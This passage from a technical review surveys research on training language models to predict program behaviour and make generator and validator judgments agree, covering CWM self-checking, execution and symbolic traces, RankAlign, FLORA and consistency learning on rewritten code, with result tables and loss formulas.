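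The researchers used this skill in two ways. In the simpler one, the model writes a set $S$ of candidate programs and predicts what each will return for the example tests $T$ that come with the problem. It then submits the program it expects to pass the most tests:

$$\text{best}=\arg\max_{s\in S}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(s,x)=y]$$

This solved more problems than submitting a single program, by up to 5.5 points according to the paper's introduction and up to 8 according to its results. The improvement comes entirely from checking, because the candidate programs stay the same.

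The other method lets the model revise its program. The model writes a draft, predicts in a separate prompt what the draft will output for each example test, and then submits or fixes it. In one problem, a program had to decide whether someone could produce a given text by pressing Backspace in place of some letters. The model's draft didn't allow for pressing Backspace when there was nothing to delete. The model correctly predicted that its draft would answer "NO" to all four examples, saw that two should be "YES", and found the mistake.

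| Version of CWM | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Released version | 49.0% | 57.4% |
| Trained further to solve problems | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Trained on both tasks, revising with predicted outputs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| The same, revising with real outputs | 65.3% | 63.8% |

On CodeContests, the model trained on both tasks solved 57.8% of the problems with its first drafts, while the model trained only to write solved 60.8%. Revision fixed 10.4% of the first model's programs and broke 5.0%, which raised its score to 63.2%. Its advantage over the writing-only model therefore came from checking. However, a model trained to revise its work is under less pressure to get the first draft right, so its first-draft score may understate how well it can write.

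The released version of CWM, which lacked the extra training, scored 4.8 points lower on CodeContests when it checked and revised its programs by the same procedure. The two abilities may even have interfered with each other in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, where a copy trained only to predict outputs was better at choosing among programs than a copy trained to do both.

### Traces in bug-fixing examples

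Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, conclude that execution traces, which are records of programs as they run, are of limited use in fine-tuning. They added traces in five formats to bug-fixing examples and used the same examples without traces as a control. They tested three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, which they also trained on ordinary coding tasks.

These results are weak evidence on whether gains in reading code transfer to writing it, because reading hardly improved. Training on the traces beat the control at predicting CRUXEval outputs in only 6 of 15 comparisons.

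The effect on writing code differed by model. The versions trained with traces beat the control in 26 of 30 comparisons for Llama and Gemma, but in only 5 of 15 for DeepSeek-Coder. Even where the traces helped, they may only have limited the damage from fine-tuning. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, Llama scored 27.3% before fine-tuning, 8.4% after fine-tuning without traces, and 10% to 16% after fine-tuning with them.

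### Learning from every possible input

An ordinary trace describes one run on one input. Symbolic execution instead treats the input as an unknown and works out which values lead down each path. This is useful for programs like the following one in C, where `x` can be any non-negative whole number that fits in memory:

```
while (x != 0)
    x = x - 2;
```

If `x` is even, the loop ends when it reaches zero. If `x` is odd, it eventually reaches 1. Subtracting 2 then wraps it around to the largest possible value, which is also odd, so the loop never ends.

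*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether models could tell if a stated property held for a C program. The 500 tasks covered five properties, such as whether a program always ends and whether it uses memory safely. Each property held in half of its tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 traces from Soteria, a symbolic execution tool, each showing a definite bug. The table shows the share of violations the model caught.

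| Training | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| Bug traces | 56.7% | 67.3% |

Training on the same C files without the traces lowered the immediate-answer score to 40.2%, so extra code doesn't explain the improvement.

Training only on programs with bugs could make a model report more violations. That may be what happened without reasoning, since accuracy on programs where the property held fell from 90.7% to 80.0%. With reasoning, the trained model scored 78.0% on those programs, but many of its errors came from running out of space before giving a verdict. Among the answers it finished, it correctly judged 90.8% of the programs where the property held and caught 77.1% of the violations. The original model, answering immediately, scored 91.2% and 50.8%. A bias towards reporting violations can't explain that difference.

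Some of the improvement carried over to properties that Soteria doesn't check. With reasoning, the model caught 94.5% of the programs that might never end, up from 82.5%. For data races, in which parallel threads interfere with each other's use of memory, its score rose from 45.0% to 69.0%. Both gains are in reading code, and Bayer and colleagues didn't test whether the model also wrote better C.

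### Matching the order of answers

Researchers can also train a model's writing and judging to agree, as Li and colleagues did by fine-tuning on pairs of answers and judgments that already matched. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of agreement that covers all candidate answers, including those the model is unlikely to give. As an example of disagreement, Gemma-2-2B's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

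Suppose a model has to name a noble gas. These made-up probabilities show how likely it is to write each of three answers as a generator, and how likely it is to say "Yes" when asked, as a validator, whether the answer is correct:

| Answer | Writes it | Says "Yes" to it |
|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Hydrogen | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Radon | 0.02 | 0.90 |

RankAlign trains the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator. For each pair, let $w$ be the answer the generator finds more probable and $l$ the other one. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

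$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(\text{Yes}\mid w)-\log p(\text{Yes}\mid l)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the difference affects the loss. With $\beta=1$, the loss for helium over hydrogen is $-\log(0.95/1.15)$, or 0.19. The generator also prefers hydrogen to radon, and that pair has a much larger loss of $-\log(0.20/1.10)$, or 1.70. Training would push the validator to accept hydrogen more readily than radon. The two orders would then match, but the validator would be wrong, because radon is a noble gas and hydrogen isn't.

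The next table shows how RankAlign affected Gemma-2-2B. Agreement is the correlation between the generator's and validator's scores, multiplied by 100. The generator's score is 100 if the correct answer is always its most probable, 50 if it is always second, and so on.

| Task | Agreement, before and after | Generator's score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 76.4, 94.2 | 19.4, 22.1 |
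| Replacing a word with a synonym | 58.4, 76.6 | 17.9, almost 0 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 6.1, 60.0 | 79.0, 52.9 |
| Trivia | 19.4, 56.8 | 52.8, 9.6 |

Agreement improved on all four tasks, but the generator became much worse on three of them. The damage wasn't inevitable, since RankAlign had little effect on the accuracy of Llama's generator on the last two tasks.

RankAlign's loss depends only on the validator's answers, yet training with it changed what Gemma was likely to write. This shows that validating and generating use some of the same parameters. It is weaker evidence that they share a representation of the answer, because careless fine-tuning can damage many abilities at once.

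Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the generator to follow the validator's order. This generally increased agreement less, and Gemma's generator score on trivia still fell to 17.0.

### Training the generator to follow the validator

A generator can have a good reason to prefer one correct answer to another. People mention helium far more often than radon, so a model should probably write "helium" more often too, even if it is equally sure that both are noble gases. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a method called FLORA that corrects for this.

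Let $p_V$ be the probability the model gives to an answer being correct. Let $p_G$ be its probability of writing the answer when asked for a correct one, and $p_{G'}$ its probability of writing it when asked for an incorrect one. An ideally consistent model would write an answer only when it believed the answer fitted the request. If $a$ is its chance of choosing the answer when it believes the answer is correct, and $b$ its chance of choosing it as an incorrect answer when it believes the answer is wrong, then

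$$p_G=p_V\,a,\qquad p_{G'}=(1-p_V)\,b$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V}=\frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\cdot\frac{b}{a}$$

Researchers can't measure $b/a$ directly, so FLORA assumes that it is close to 1. The method then scores each answer $y$ as

$$s(y)=\log p_G(y)-\log p_{G'}(y)$$

Continuing the example, suppose the model is asked for an element that isn't a noble gas:

| Answer | Writes it as a correct answer | Writes it as an incorrect answer | Corrected score |
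|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.4 |
| Radon | 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.0 |
| Hydrogen | 0.10 | 0.30 | -1.1 |

The corrected scores already follow the validator's order, so the model doesn't have to write "radon" more often. When the orders differ, FLORA trains the generator on pairs in which $y^+$ is the answer the validator rates higher and $y^-$ the other one:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(s(y^+)-s(y^-)\big)$$

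For radon and hydrogen, this loss is about 0.02, but it would be 1.79 without the correction. A version of FLORA that needs less computation replaces $p_{G'}$ with the probability of the answer when no question is given.

The researchers tested FLORA on instruction-following, category membership, and Python solutions to HumanEval problems. They put the variable names in every correct solution in capitals, which made these solutions less probable without making them wrong. If the incorrect solutions kept their usual names, training could have taught the models to favour capitals instead of correct code. The table gives the HumanEval results for the version that uses $p_{G'}$. Ranking is the percentage chance that the generator scores a correct program above an incorrect one.

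| Training | Gemma-4-31B, ranking | Gemma-4-31B, agreement | Qwen-3.5-9B, ranking | Qwen-3.5-9B, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 22.4 | 65.7 | 30.4 |
| Labelled examples only | 84.5 | 28.5 | 94.1 | 56.3 |
| RankAlign | 86.9 | 40.9 | 90.2 | 69.5 |
| FLORA | 94.2 | 76.3 | 88.9 | 68.5 |

FLORA worked best for Gemma. For Qwen, ordinary training on labelled examples led to better rankings of the programs than FLORA did, although it produced less agreement. Because FLORA also trains the generator and the validator directly on labelled examples, it is hard to attribute all of Gemma's improvement to alignment, or to treat the result as a pure case of transfer from reading to writing.

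FLORA improved the validator's accuracy on HumanEval by 14 to 17 points, so the agreement didn't come from making the validator worse. But the validator ranks programs it is given rather than writing them, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that a model's answers improve under greedy decoding.

As with Li and colleagues' trivia results, agreement can rise without accuracy, because these losses reward matching scores, whichever side was right.

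### Completing rewritten code

Consistency training can also use different versions of the same program. In *Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and the beginning of a program, then trained them to complete the program correctly after its beginning was rewritten. For example, if a program begins with `if n % 2 == 0:`, the next line might return "even", but if the condition changes to `if n % 2 != 0:`, that line has to return "odd". Other rewrites renamed variables or swapped lines that didn't depend on each other.

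The training puts extra weight on the tokens that the rewrite changed. If $\delta_j$ is 1 for a changed token $o_j$ and 0 for any other, the main loss for a rewritten program is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}=-\sum_j \delta_j \log p(o_j\mid \text{everything before it})$$

A second term rewards the model's attention heads for drawing on the changed tokens. The table shows average results for four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Consistency is the share of problems that a model completed correctly in every version, excluding those it failed in every version.

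| Training | Solved at first attempt | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 32% |
| Original programs only | 49% | 33% |
| Rewritten programs, without the special losses | 57% | 38% |
| Rewritten programs, with the special losses | 63% | 50% |

The last two rows use the same programs, so the special losses helped beyond the effect of extra data. But a model that simply writes more correct programs will tend to get a higher consistency score, so the score doesn't measure reading separately from writing.

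The task combines the two abilities, since the model has to read the beginning of a program to write the rest. Ren and colleagues didn't ask the models what any of the programs returned. Testing the trained models on this would show whether training to complete rewritten code also improves reading.
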